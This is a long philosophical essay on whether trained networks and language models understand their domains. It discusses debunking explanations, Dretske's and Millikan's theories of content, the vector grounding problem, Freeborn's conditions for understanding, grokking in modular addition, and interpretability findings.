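Many explanations of how a model produces its output don't rule out understanding. An account of a person's neurons doesn't normally compete with the explanation that she reached for the glass because she was thirsty. Someone who says that matrix multiplication rules out belief needs to explain why the two cases differ. Predicting the next word might also involve reasoning. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to produce the conclusion of a logical argument, which it might do by reasoning or by copying a familiar phrase. The training objective is compatible with both.

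The second test is how informative the explanation is. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is out of the room. A model passes if it says that Sally will look in the basket. If it passes because it can keep track of other people's beliefs, it should also succeed in quite different stories about mistaken people. "It predicts the next word" would fit any answer, right or wrong. If the model instead matches superficial patterns, small changes to the story should make it fail, but that hypothesis goes well beyond a description of how people trained it.

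A calculation with made-up numbers shows what a good debunking story does. Suppose a tutor thinks a student is as likely as not to understand fractions, so the odds are 1 to 1. The student then passes a test. The rule for updating the odds is

new odds = old odds × (chance of passing with understanding ÷ chance of passing without it).

A tutor starts with even odds that a student understands the subject, and the student then passes a test. If students who understand have a 90% chance of passing and those who don't have a 10% chance, the odds that this student understands rise to 9 to 1. If the tutor then learns that the student had seen the answers beforehand, the odds return to 1 to 1, because a student with no understanding would also have had a 90% chance of passing. Learning instead that nerve signals moved the student's pencil would have left the odds at 9 to 1, because that is true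 whether or not a student understands.

An account of a system's origins is good evidence against understanding when it would lead us to expect the same behaviour without understanding. Ned Block's conversation machine is a clear case, since its programmers wrote every line it prints. Chollet's hashtable is nearly as clear, and because we know its entries stop at 100 degrees, we can also predict where it will fail. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that language models' reports of conscious experience are a plausible case too. The training text is full of people's descriptions of pain and joy, so a model would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

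Even then, the odds that the student understands fractions only return to what they were before the test. A student who saw the answers might still understand them, and the tutor would need a new test to find out.

Other debunking stories are meant to rule out any mental explanation. The linguist Emily Bender and others argued in 2021 that a language model's text cannot rest on any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might still learn to represent what people believe and want, from text and from later training on people's preferences. Similarly, someone who says that a program can't feel pain because it has no body needs to show that pain requires a body, and cognitive scientists still dispute whether it does. I think it's right to ask for this, since a claim that something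 is impossible needs more support than a claim that we lack evidence for it.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. People naturally credit chatbots with mental states, and they take this as some initial support for crediting chatbots with beliefs and desires. They use "belief" in a thin sense, for an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness. This starting point doesn't carry over well to weather models, which hardly anyone thinks of as having minds, but the two tests apply to any model.

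### Where the comparison might fail

The people who build a weather model know what humidity is, whereas evolution, which produced humans, has no concepts. One could conclude that the model's meanings come from its makers, while people's meanings must be their own because they had no maker to get them from.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, develops an objection along these lines. A programmer's design is enough to explain what a computer is supposed to do, just as a designer's plan explains what a corkscrew is for. It is less clear that natural selection can explain what minds are for. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that selection only removes organisms and doesn't create their traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharper teeth. Her brother, who lacks them, starves, while she survives and passes them on to a daughter. The daughter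 has sharp teeth because of the mutation and inheritance, not because her uncle died.

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether Sober is right, so Nanay adds a separate problem. If your heart is for pumping because selection favoured your ancestors' hearts for pumping, we have to explain what makes your heart the same type of thing as theirs. Shape can't explain it, because malformed hearts are still hearts. Shared descent can't either, because an eagle's wing descends from an amphibian's foreleg but is a different type of thing. Nanay argues that the only workable answer refers to what hearts are for, which makes the explanation circular.

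This may well defeat Dennett's claim that our content is derived in just the same way as a computer's, but the argument from parity does not need that claim. A physics teacher has the concept of pressure before the pupil does and plans the lesson around it. When the lesson works, the pupil has the concept too, partly because the teacher already had it.

Dennett also imagines a world where far-sighted breeders have secretly shaped living things throughout history, with explicit reasons for every change. The biologists he asked agreed that there are no sure marks of such interference. The discovery that visitors had altered our own ancestors in this way would be astonishing news about prehistory, but it would give us no reason to doubt that engineers understand pipes.

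Nanay's contrast also fits hand-written programs better than trained networks. The makers' design explains why a network's output counts as a forecast of rain, but not what a particular unit in the middle of the network responds to, because no programmer specified that. Nanay himself says that systems that acquire abilities without built-in routines have made it more promising to argue that a computer's content is not derived at all.

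On this view, a model could understand its domain even though people chose its training objective for their own ends. An energy company trains a network to predict wind because the company wants to know how much to expect, and the network itself has no interest in wind. But people also breed sheepdogs to suit shepherds, and a sheepdog can still tell where the sheep are going. Governments pay for engineering courses because they want bridges, and the students learn to understand bridges even if they only wanted a degree.

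Makers' purposes don't even settle what an artefact is good for. Dennett points out that someone might try to invent an alarm clock and produce something useful only as a paperweight. A robot might change in response to its surroundings until its designers' account of its internal states is out of date. The worry that only the makers understand the domain does have some force for labels. A column of outputs stands for rainfall in millimetres partly because people said so, and the network would produce the same numbers if they renamed it. Any grasp of rain the network has would have to lie in how its internal quantities depend on one another and on the data, and labels don't provide those relationships.

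The last difference is that a child keeps learning after school, while many networks keep the parameters they had when training stopped. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tied meaning to a system's own history of learning, suggested to Dennett that an artefact could acquire original content but couldn't have it when first made. Dennett replied that a system's readiness to respond sensibly to new situations matters more than any particular history. In his view, learning while in use is an important sign of real content, because a system that can adapt quickly will usually have done so recently.

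That reply works well for the models that inferred the rules of unfamiliar games while their parameters stayed fixed. It is weaker for a weather network, which can respond to a new pressure pattern but can't revise its methods when they fail. The brain-injured engineer, who could no longer learn but still understood fluids, is a better reply in that case. But when a system can no longer learn, we lose a good way to detect understanding.

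These replies remove an objection to machine understanding without showing that any model understands anything. Having a maker doesn't disqualify a thermostat from understanding temperature either, and presumably it fails to understand for other reasons. Dennett argued for thirty years that being artefacts was no obstacle for computers. Yet *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of his last major book on the mind, reports that he doubted they would soon develop genuine comprehension, because they lacked autonomy and the social practices that had nurtured it in people. Nanay, who took the other side of the argument about artefacts, also denied that it could settle whether computers think, and concluded that philosophers would have to examine the complicated details of how the machines work.

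## The view that learning makes knowledge the system's own

A dog trained to fetch the newspaper seems to know something, while a thermostat built to switch on the heating does not, although people are responsible for both. Fred Dretske thought the difference was learning. The dog was changed by its own experience, whereas an engineer arranged the thermostat's parts. On this view, a system's history does matter, and the relevant distinction is whether the system learned or somebody programmed it.

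Dretske tries to explain how a state inside a system could have original content, or meaning of its own. A network could hardly understand the weather if its numbers had no such content, but having it may not be enough for understanding.

### Dretske's dog and rat

Dretske first drew the line in a different place, in a 1985 lecture called "Machines and the Mental". He described a dog that police had trained to find marijuana in luggage. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, so in one sense the state means that marijuana is there. That state also makes the dog's tail wag. Dretske still denied that the dog believes there is marijuana in the bag. He argued that the state causes the wagging, but the fact that it means marijuana doesn't help explain the wagging. When the handler smells marijuana and wags a finger, what the handler's brain state means does help explain the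 movement. He compared this to a doorbell. When the bell rings, someone is usually at the door, and a person's exposure to that correlation changes what the sound makes them do.

Beckermann (1989), in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objected that the same goes for dogs. If an owner always rings a bell when there is food in the kitchen, the dog soon runs to the kitchen at the sound, and the correlation between the bell and food explains this just as well. Beckermann also doubted that meaning causes anything, even in people. If the owner starts ringing the bell only when it rains, the bell now means rain, but the dog still runs to the kitchen.

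In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave an account that includes trained animals and also suggests an answer about the bell. Lockery and Stich (1989) set out its steps in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. One thing indicates another when the two are strongly correlated, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of good growth. Indication is common, since in a dry place the same ring also indicates a wet year. An indicator represents something only if it has the function of indicating it, so Dretske had to explain where functions come from.

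Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. Suppose a friend's garage door opens on a warm afternoon because a thermostat controls it. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bent a metal strip, closed a circuit and started the motor. The structuring cause is the reason someone connected a thermostat to the door in the first place, perhaps because the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Dretske thought that meaning belongs in this second kind of explanation, of why a system has the connections it has.

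The engineer who designs an ordinary thermostat connects its metal strip to the heater because the strip's curve indicates the temperature. The indication therefore explains the wiring, but only through the engineer's beliefs and aims. Dretske wanted to explain what beliefs are, so he couldn't start from someone else's. In a later essay, which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes at length, he compared such an explanation to a recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient.

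On Dretske's view, a rat's brain state can acquire a function through learning, without an engineer to assign it one. Suppose a rat is in a box where pressing a lever brings food, but only while a light is on. At first, the brain state that indicates the light has no effect on pressing. The rat presses by accident, gets food, and after enough repetitions that state comes to cause pressing. This would not have happened if the food had not depended on the light, so the fact that the state indicates the light helps explain why it now causes pressing. At that point, according to Dretske, the state acquires the function of indicating the light and has "a genuine meaning". It counts as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

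Beckermann's dog fits this account well. The bell's past connection with food explains why the dog runs to the kitchen, and it still does on the first rainy day. Lockery and Stich found that Dretske's account also agreed with what biologists knew about conditioning, but they thought it was a poor model of human thought. A network that met Dretske's conditions might therefore have a grasp of its domain more like the rat's grasp of the light than an engineer's grasp of pressure.

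### Functions from selection

The philosopher Ruth Millikan took her idea of function from biology. A heart is for pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts exist now. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping, which is why it counts as faulty. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan explores the idea that categories such as belief are defined by functions of this kind, which are fixed by history rather than present behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* covers theories that explain mental content through functions. Most of these theories appeal to natural selection or a similar process.

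Millikan focuses on whatever uses a signal. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there really was danger, so the slap means danger. It would still mean danger if nine slaps out of ten were false alarms, as long as the tenth saved enough beavers. Dretske, by contrast, starts with a strong correlation. On Millikan's account, a system can also have content without having learned anything itself, because selection among its ancestors is enough.

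*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies these ideas to language models. The problem is based on one that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each unfamiliar symbol leads only to more symbols. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but one trained only on text seems equally stuck.

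The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition can be met indirectly, through a long chain of sources. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A model trained on human writing is one link further along that chain.

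For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that developers do after the initial training. People rank several of the language model's answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to give answers that would rank highly. If truth is one of the ranking criteria, internal states that help the model give true answers persist because of the information they carry. A false answer then counts as an error by a standard outside language.

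More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe situations than situations themselves, so a network with limited capacity may do better by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. They think this is most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games. But a robot body adds nothing if the language model inside it never trains on the robot's successes and failures.

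None of this is meant to show that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), a reply to the first version of the paper, asks what the result is good for if it doesn't show that. Coelho Mollo and Millière think content may be necessary for understanding but is far from sufficient. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges, but nobody thinks they understand edges.

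*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023) denies that language models get even this far. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper came out in 2026.) Cojocariu finds the theory convincing for frogs, because a frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry. But Cojocariu argues that training selects a language model for producing suitable language, and that any connection it has with the world comes from the people who rate its answers.

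Learning from people's judgments doesn't seem, by itself, to prevent a system from having knowledge of its own, since pupils also learn about uranium from teachers who mark their answers. But raters reward what they believe, which isn't always true. If most of them wrongly think that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, training will favour a state that makes the model agree. It is then hard to say whether that state's function is to track facts about the wall or the opinions of raters. This problem largely doesn't arise for weather networks, because training compares their forecasts with records based on measurements, not with raters' opinions.

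Cojocariu also has a more basic objection. A child who learns the word "cat" already has a connection with cats from seeing, touching and caring about them, and Cojocariu thinks language can only build on such experience. If that is right, no amount of selection would help a network that experiences nothing to understand. The objection concerns consciousness more than learning, and it would rule out understanding in a weather network for the same reason as in a chatbot.

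### Hand-set, fitted and trained

The engineer who derives the weights for the heated rod and types them in is like the thermostat's designer. The temperature on the left affects the output because the engineer knew how heat spreads, so on Dretske's account the program's numbers are about heat only because the engineer's thoughts are.

With fitted weights, gradient descent takes over part of the engineer's job, and the arithmetic is close to what happens to the rat. Suppose a small network starts by forecasting 3 millimetres of rain every day. On four days, the rain turns out to be 5, 5, 1 and 1 millimetres. Inside the network are two units whose activity can be 1 or −1, and neither affects the forecast yet because the weights that connect them to it are zero. Unit A is at 1 on the two wet days and −1 on the two dry ones. Unit B is at 1 on one wet day and one dry day, and at −1 on the others.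 If the objective is the average squared error, then for each weight

slope = 2 × average of [(forecast − rain) × activity].

The errors are −2, −2, 2 and 2. The slope for unit A is 2 × (−2 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −4, so a step size of 0.1 raises its weight from 0 to 0.4. For unit B the products cancel, so the slope is zero and the weight does not change. Unit A now affects the forecast because its activity indicated rain, and no engineer had to know that it did.

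On this view, a model's knowledge can be its own even though people chose its training objective. Dretske didn't think a rat's belief was the experimenter's just because the experimenter had decided that the rat would get food only when the light was on.

The three fitted weights for the rod are a weak example, because the people who set up the fit chose which three temperatures mattered. If they had connected all hundred points along the rod to the output, and training on varied data had brought every weight except the right three close to zero, training would have established that only a point and its immediate neighbours matter. Training determines even more in a large network, because nobody specifies what its internal units should respond to. Dretske's account therefore gives a reason to treat trained networks differently from hand-written solvers, but the strength of that reason depends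 on how much the network learned and how much people specified.

The view may also attribute content to too many systems. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common device that keeps something like an oven at a set temperature. People also tune its settings for successful behaviour. If an engineer tunes the controller by hand, Dretske can class it with the thermostat. But some controllers tune themselves by trial and error, and Dretske would probably have to grant them a very small amount of content, which is perhaps no stranger than granting some to a sea slug.

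### Two identical files

Two programs could use the same weights, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, even if an engineer derived them for one and gradient descent found them for the other. The programs would give the same output for every input, including the same wrong output when someone doubles the grid spacing. Yet on Dretske's account, only the one with learned weights could have content of its own. This raises the question of what that content amounts to if it makes no difference to what the program does.

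The philosopher Donald Davidson described an extreme case of this kind in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing next to it. The strike destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and continues writing philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson thought that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by his words, because he never learned them.

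Many people who base content on history accept this consequence. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, accept it for what they call a "Swamp LLM", a language model that has the right parameters without the right history.

Their main reason is that they want a theory of content to separate it from mere correlation and to explain how a system can get something wrong. The rod program shows why history might be needed. On the doubled grid, its weights are wrong for this rod but exactly right for one whose material spreads heat four times as readily. The three numbers alone don't determine whether the program is wrong about this rod or right about another one. The engineer's intention can determine this for the derived weights, and the training data can determine it for the fitted ones. If the same three numbers came from a burst of static on the disk, there would be no fact about which rod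 they were for, so the program would not be making a mistake.

Dretske can add that content is meant to explain why a system has its present structure, not to predict what it will do next. Two things with the same structure can have it for different reasons. He pointed out that a hundred-dollar bill made in someone's basement may look genuine and pass as genuine but still be counterfeit.

Another defence is that nothing like Swampman ever happens, since a network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings and nobody will hit on a trained one by chance. This defence doesn't work for the rod, because Agyei-Baah and colleagues' fitted weights were so close to the textbook ones that rounding both sets to four decimal places would leave practically identical files. The view's implication is also easier to accept for the rod than for Swampman, because the derived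 weights do have a meaning, even if it comes from the engineer.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids the problem by defining function without reference to history. A system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if those people don't know about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but the paper argues that forming the plates was still the minerals' function. Two identical networks doing the same job would then have the same content, however they came about. This suits researchers who look inside a network to find out how it will perform in its present use. But it makes content depend on people's intentions again, and Dretske would object that this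 explains content using something that already has content.

The two files are equal as evidence of what a program has grasped about heat. Dretske's account offers a way to decide whether the content belongs to the program or its makers, but it gives no reason to think that the fitted program understands more about how heat behaves than the derived one.

### Whether a frozen network has learned anything

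The word "learned" may overstate what the network did. A rat's learning mechanism is in its own head, whereas gradient descent is code separate from the network. People stop running that code when training ends, and the copies of the network they then install on other computers have never been through training. One could therefore say that the training run learned something and the network is only a record of it.

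Millikan's theory can easily accommodate a copied network. No frog carried out the natural selection that gave its eyes their function, and a copied network has likewise inherited what worked. Dretske's theory requires a change within the individual, but the network's parameters did change, and a state that has acquired a function keeps it after the learning stops. These replies defend the claim that the network's states have content, but they won't satisfy someone who thinks that knowledge is an achievement belonging to whatever did the learning.

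Language models can also learn without an optimiser, by picking up a task from examples in their input while their parameters stay the same. This is called in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. GPT-3 did well when they then asked it for the codes of other colours.

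Coelho Mollo and Millière also report a 2024 result by von Oswald and others on how this might work. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict sequences. The networks developed their own form of gradient descent, which they carried out while processing an input.

A small calculation shows how fixed numbers can do this. Suppose the input contains two solved cases, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and asks for the answer to 4. An ordinary learner could fit the rule answer = w × number, starting with w = 0. If the objective is half the squared error, added up over the two cases, the slope is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −15. A step size of 0.2 moves w to 3, and the answer is 12. A network can get there without storing w. It multiplies each earlier answer by its own number and by the new number, adds the results and scales the total by 0.2:

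0.2 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 12.

If the solved cases are 1 → 5 and 2 → 10 instead, the same calculation gives 20. The new examples change what the network does with a 4, even though the 0.2 stays the same. One step is enough here because the step size suits these numbers. Other cases would take several steps, which a network can spread over several layers. Researchers have also proposed other explanations of in-context learning, and large models may use more than one method.

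In-context learning refutes the claim that a network with frozen parameters can't learn. It resembles Dretske's doorbell in that exposure to a correlation changes what a later input causes. The models that worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games were learning this way on a larger scale. Training gave them the ability to do so, just as evolution gave rats the ability to learn.

However, a model usually loses what it learns from examples in its input once that text is gone, and this may be a small part of what it knows. Working out the code for navy blue from a few examples of other colours requires already knowing roughly what navy blue is, and GPT-3 learned that in training. A network that predicts tomorrow's weather from today's normally gets no solved examples in its input, so if it knows anything about the weather, it learned it in training.

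## The view that internal structure decides

A natural reply to Dretske is that if two rod programs hold the same three weights and do the same things with them, either both understand heat or neither does, wherever the weights came from. On this view, we find out whether a model understands its domain by examining what it contains and what it can do with those contents, and its history can at most suggest where to look.

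### Four conditions

Freeborn works the view out in detail for machines. On his account, a system understands a property of some target when it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system is an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable rules, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

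One of his examples is a physics student with pen, paper and a sample of barium-137m, whose nuclei are unstable. She writes down

dN/dt = −λN,

which means that the sample decays at a rate proportional to N, the number of nuclei left. Once she has looked up the half-life, which fixes λ, she can work out that an eighth of the nuclei will remain after three half-lives. The equation is her model. It is adequate rather than exact, because individual nuclei decay at random. Her bridge principles are that N stands for the number of nuclei and t for the time on the laboratory clock. A student who had only copied out a table of past counts could give some of the same answers but would have nothing to derive them from.

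Freeborn deliberately leaves consciousness, language and a grasp of causes out of his conditions. He also leaves open what makes an internal state about something, and suggests that an account like Dretske's, Millikan's or Dennett's would do. This is a significant concession because, if Millikan is right, a system's history determines whether its states are about anything. The bridge principles would then make understanding depend on history as well as internal structure.

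Training isn't one of the conditions either. A hand-written fluid solver meets them too, since it contains equations that track how real fluids move, fixed rules for what each grid value stands for, and a procedure for deriving a forecast. So the conditions give no reason to favour a network over a solver just because the network was trained.

### Where the system ends

In a neural network, the bridge principles are largely code that people wrote. Freeborn describes the whole process as a chain:

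situation → encoded input → internal states → raw output → prediction.

Training sets the parameters that turn the encoded input into the raw output. People write the encoding, which might turn light into pixel values, and the decoding, which might pick the answer with the highest score. Freeborn counts both as part of the system that understands. To stop anyone from inventing a flattering interpretation afterwards, he requires both steps to be fixed before use and to run automatically.

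In one example, Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 parameters on points in space, each labelled with a number that was zero on the surface of a doughnut, negative inside it and positive outside. After training, standard code extracted the surface where the network's output was zero and found exactly one hole, although the training data included no explicit information about holes. Freeborn concludes that the system understands, in his sense, that the doughnut has one hole.

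But people wrote the code that counts holes. Without that code, the network still produces a surface with a hole in it, but nothing in the system works out that there is one hole, so the system seems to fail the fourth condition. Freeborn wavers on whether the code is part of the system. His main description includes it, but a footnote treats the step that extracts the surface as the investigator's tool.

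If the code counts as part of the system, the contrast between maker and artefact is less sharp. The understanding would belong to the running program and not to the people, but the program includes some of their knowledge, written as code. Freeborn accepts that a whole system can have what its parts lack. For example, when honeybees return from a source of nectar, their dances encode its direction and distance. Other bees watch several dances and in effect average them, though no single bee can do the trigonometry.

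However, somebody could attach enough hand-written physics to a poor network that the system qualifies mainly because of the physics. Freeborn suggests a stricter requirement, that the written and learned parts form a single reliable competence and that the written part isn't something we should credit to an outside user. This brings a judgement about credit back into an account that was supposed to depend on structure. The judgement is especially hard in his example of planetary orbits, where people had built an ellipse into the system before training.

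### Telling a rule from a table

The condition about memorising needs a test, and Freeborn offers two. His main example is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For instance, 110 + 5 = 115, which leaves 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Suppose the data consist of 60% of them, or 7,661, with their answers.

One test is compression. A hypothesis H compresses the data D when

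L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D).

Here L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) is the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to specify whatever the hypothesis does not determine. An answer between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits, so listing all 7,661 answers takes about 52,000. A program that adds and keeps the remainder might take 500 bits and determine every answer. A rule of the same length that got a tenth of the answers wrong would also need a list of 766 exceptions. Each exception would take about 20 bits to identify the pair and correct its answer, bringing the total to roughly 16,000. That is still much shorter than the full list, so compression comes in degrees. A system that only memorises has the full list as its hypothesis and saves nothing.

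Compression isn't enough, because a system can compress its data by relying on the wrong pattern. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, "green background means cow" is a short rule that fits the data well but fails to identify a cow on a beach.

The other test is stability. If someone changes a feature that shouldn't affect the answer, the prediction should stay roughly the same. For addition modulo 113, the pairs (110, 5), (5, 110) and (109, 6) should all give 2. A system that has memorised only the first pair can't be expected to get the others right. Somebody has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that depends on the property in question. Swapping the numbers, for example, makes no difference to addition but does to subtraction.

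Neither test is enough on its own. A program that answers 7 to every question is short and perfectly stable, and only the requirement that the model be adequate rules it out. A complete table of all 12,769 answers is always right and always stable, so only its length counts against it, and the same is true of Block's conversation machine.

Length is also hard to measure in a network. The network Freeborn trained on this task has roughly 400,000 parameters, so even at one bit each its file would be longer than the table. He therefore refers to a system's *effective* description length, which is meant to reflect how complicated its strategy is rather than its file size. To estimate that, researchers must find out what the parameters do.

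### A network that stops memorising

Freeborn's network was a small transformer. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the decoding step picked the highest. Freeborn trained it on a random 60% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got almost every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs for many more steps, until its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

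Freeborn looked at the scores to see what had changed. For any one answer, they form a grid with 113 rows and 113 columns. Fourier analysis breaks this grid into waves, each with a frequency along the rows and a frequency along the columns. If the network is adding, its scores should depend only on the sum of the two numbers, so they should be constant along diagonals. For example, (110, 5) and (109, 6) have the same sum and should get the same score. Only waves with equal frequencies in both directions are constant along these diagonals, and they make up 113 of the 12,769 possible waves. An arbitrary table would spread across many frequencies, but Freeborn found a pattern concentrated on a few.

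This is good evidence of a rule, although the scores are still outputs. Other researchers have worked out how a similar network gets them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Neel Nanda and others took apart a one-layer transformer trained on the same problem. That network treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. To add 55 and 71 it turns 55 steps and then another 71, which takes it once round and on to 13, the right remainder. It combines the two turns with the usual formulas for adding angles, such as

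cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

It then scores each possible answer c by how close c is to the place it has reached:

score = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is how many times faster than the basic clock the circle turns. With k = 1, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. With k = 20, to take an arbitrary figure, 12 scores only 0.44, but 30 now scores 0.998 because the extra 17 steps take it almost exactly three times round. Adding the two circles gives 2 for 13, 1.58 for 30 and 1.44 for 12. The network in Nanda's study used five frequencies, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them.

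Nanda and others also switched off parts of the network at different points in training, a technique called ablation. They found that the circuit for rotating had formed before test accuracy jumped, and that the jump came while the network was losing its memorised answers. So for part of training the network contained a general method but still failed the test, and nobody could have known this from its answers.

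Nobody gave the network the method, but people did influence whether it found one. They trained it with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that favours simpler solutions. Freeborn's claim that a network trained without the penalty goes on memorising indefinitely seems too strong, since *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of grokking without it. The task also had a simple rule that this kind of network could represent.

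Freeborn doesn't claim that the network understands arithmetic in general. People fixed the modulus and the meaning of every symbol in advance, and there is no way to ask the network for a remainder after division by 114. Within those limits, though, it seems to meet the view's requirement of a compact method that matches the structure of the problem.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Freeborn mostly leaves language models aside because he thinks they raise two separate questions: whether they understand language, and whether that gives them an understanding of the world. Beckmann and Queloz, who do discuss language models, start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections" and distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a model connects.

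At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, and it was strongest only when the bridge was really the subject. When the researchers amplified it, Claude brought every conversation round to the bridge. Asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered with the Golden Gate Bridge itself. So the pattern affects what the model writes, as well as being correlated with the subject. (Researchers still debate how reliably the method behind this discovery picks out a model's real internal features.)

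The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. Certain layers of a language model respond to the pattern for the bridge by adding one for San Francisco, and experiments that interfere with those layers support the idea that models recall facts this way. Beckmann and Queloz also cite Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any view of the board. Nanda and others trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The probes identified almost perfectly whether a square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. When the researchers edited the activity to change a square, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

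The top tier is principled understanding, where a model replaces a collection of facts with the rule that generates them. The example is the circuit for modular addition. This tier has the clearest mechanism, but the network was trained only on sums, so it isn't a language model in the ordinary sense. Freeborn cites a study by Nikankin and others which found that real language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each of which works for some sums, rather than with a memorised table or the general rule.

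Beckmann and Queloz recognise this untidiness and argue that language models run several mechanisms in parallel, which makes their understanding very unlike ours even where it is real. They think people should study how these unfamiliar minds work instead of asking for a yes or no on whether they understand. That is sensible advice for researchers, but it leaves open whether a collection of partial methods amounts to understanding the domain.

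### Understanding in pieces

Freeborn thinks a trained model often does understand its domain, but only in a fractured form. He expects a typical trained network to track real regularities by combining many methods that each work only for some region of inputs. Its internal quantities usually won't match the domain's natural variables, and it may mix things that ought to be separate. Some of the regularities it finds may hold only in the training data. A small change can move an input from a region where one method works to a region where another fails.

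He takes an extreme example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a network to return whatever number it was given. The network handled other nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. It had learned something other than "repeat the input" that worked for every training example.

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can represent a great many patchwork solutions. Gradient descent improves the answers a little at a time, so it is likely to reach one of these before a single general rule. Once the patchwork predicts well, the objective provides little pressure to replace it. Weight decay supplied some of that pressure in networks trained on modular addition, and people can also build a symmetry or a conservation law into the architecture.

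A theory made of unrelated parts also gives less reason for trust. Evidence that Newton's laws work for cannonballs supports using them for planets, because the same laws cover both. If a network handles two kinds of case with unrelated methods, success on one gives little reason to expect success on the other. The addition network was like this before grokking, since getting 110 + 5 right gave no reason to expect it to get 5 + 110 right.

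None of this cleanly separates networks from people. Freeborn points out that a physicist catching a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations and would probably miss it on the Moon, but he still counts the catch as real understanding. Unlike a fractured network, however, the physicist can also write the equations down.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

If networks can give the same answers by tidy or untidy means, it would help to compare two that differ only in that way. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found such a pair using Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site produced the next generation by altering their networks, sometimes adding units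 or connections. Visitors didn't need a goal in mind. One line of pictures eventually led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same architecture but random initial weights, and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same colour at every pixel. The two skulls look identical. A pixel's position is the only input, so each skull shows its network's output across the whole domain. The researchers could also draw the activity of every internal unit as a picture.

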